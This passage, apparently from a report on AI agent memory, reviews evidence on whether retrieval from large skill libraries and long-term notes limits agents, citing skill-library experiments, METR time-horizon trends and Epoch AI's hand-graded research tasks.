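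The most useful library size varies too. In *CaSKG* (2026), two models did simulated household tasks with libraries of 200 to 2,000 skills. MiniMax-M2.7 did best with 1,000 and Qwen3.5-397B with 500. But the format of the skills can matter more than their number. *SkillAlign* (2026) tested MiniMax M2.7 on the same kind of household task with 1,000 skills. The agent scored 47.9 with the full text of the skills and 72.1 with compressed versions. Even with compressed versions, its score fell when the library grew to 2,000.

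### Indirect evidence from long tasks and research

The most capable agents' progress on long tasks isn't slowing, though it might be if retrieval were already holding them back. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

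Longer tasks usually require an agent to keep track of more, so these results are evidence against a severe limit at these memory sizes. But they do not isolate retrieval, because METR did not hold the tasks fixed while increasing how much the agent had stored. Most of the tasks also involved software, where an agent can often search for an exact name and run a test to check the result. An agent could do well on a day's programming and still have trouble with five years of notes. Faster progress in other abilities could also hide increasing difficulty with retrieval.

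In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. Deciding which of many results matter resembles the relevance problem, and it evidently remains hard for models that do very well on tests with a definite answer.

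That difficulty could equally come from poor judgement about research, since a model may have every result in its context and still fail to identify the important one. Epoch did not vary how much material the models had to handle, so its findings can't show whether a larger store made the problem worse. They do show that performance on this kind of work follows general ability only loosely. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's overall index of benchmark scores, but Fable scored 17 points higher on these tasks.
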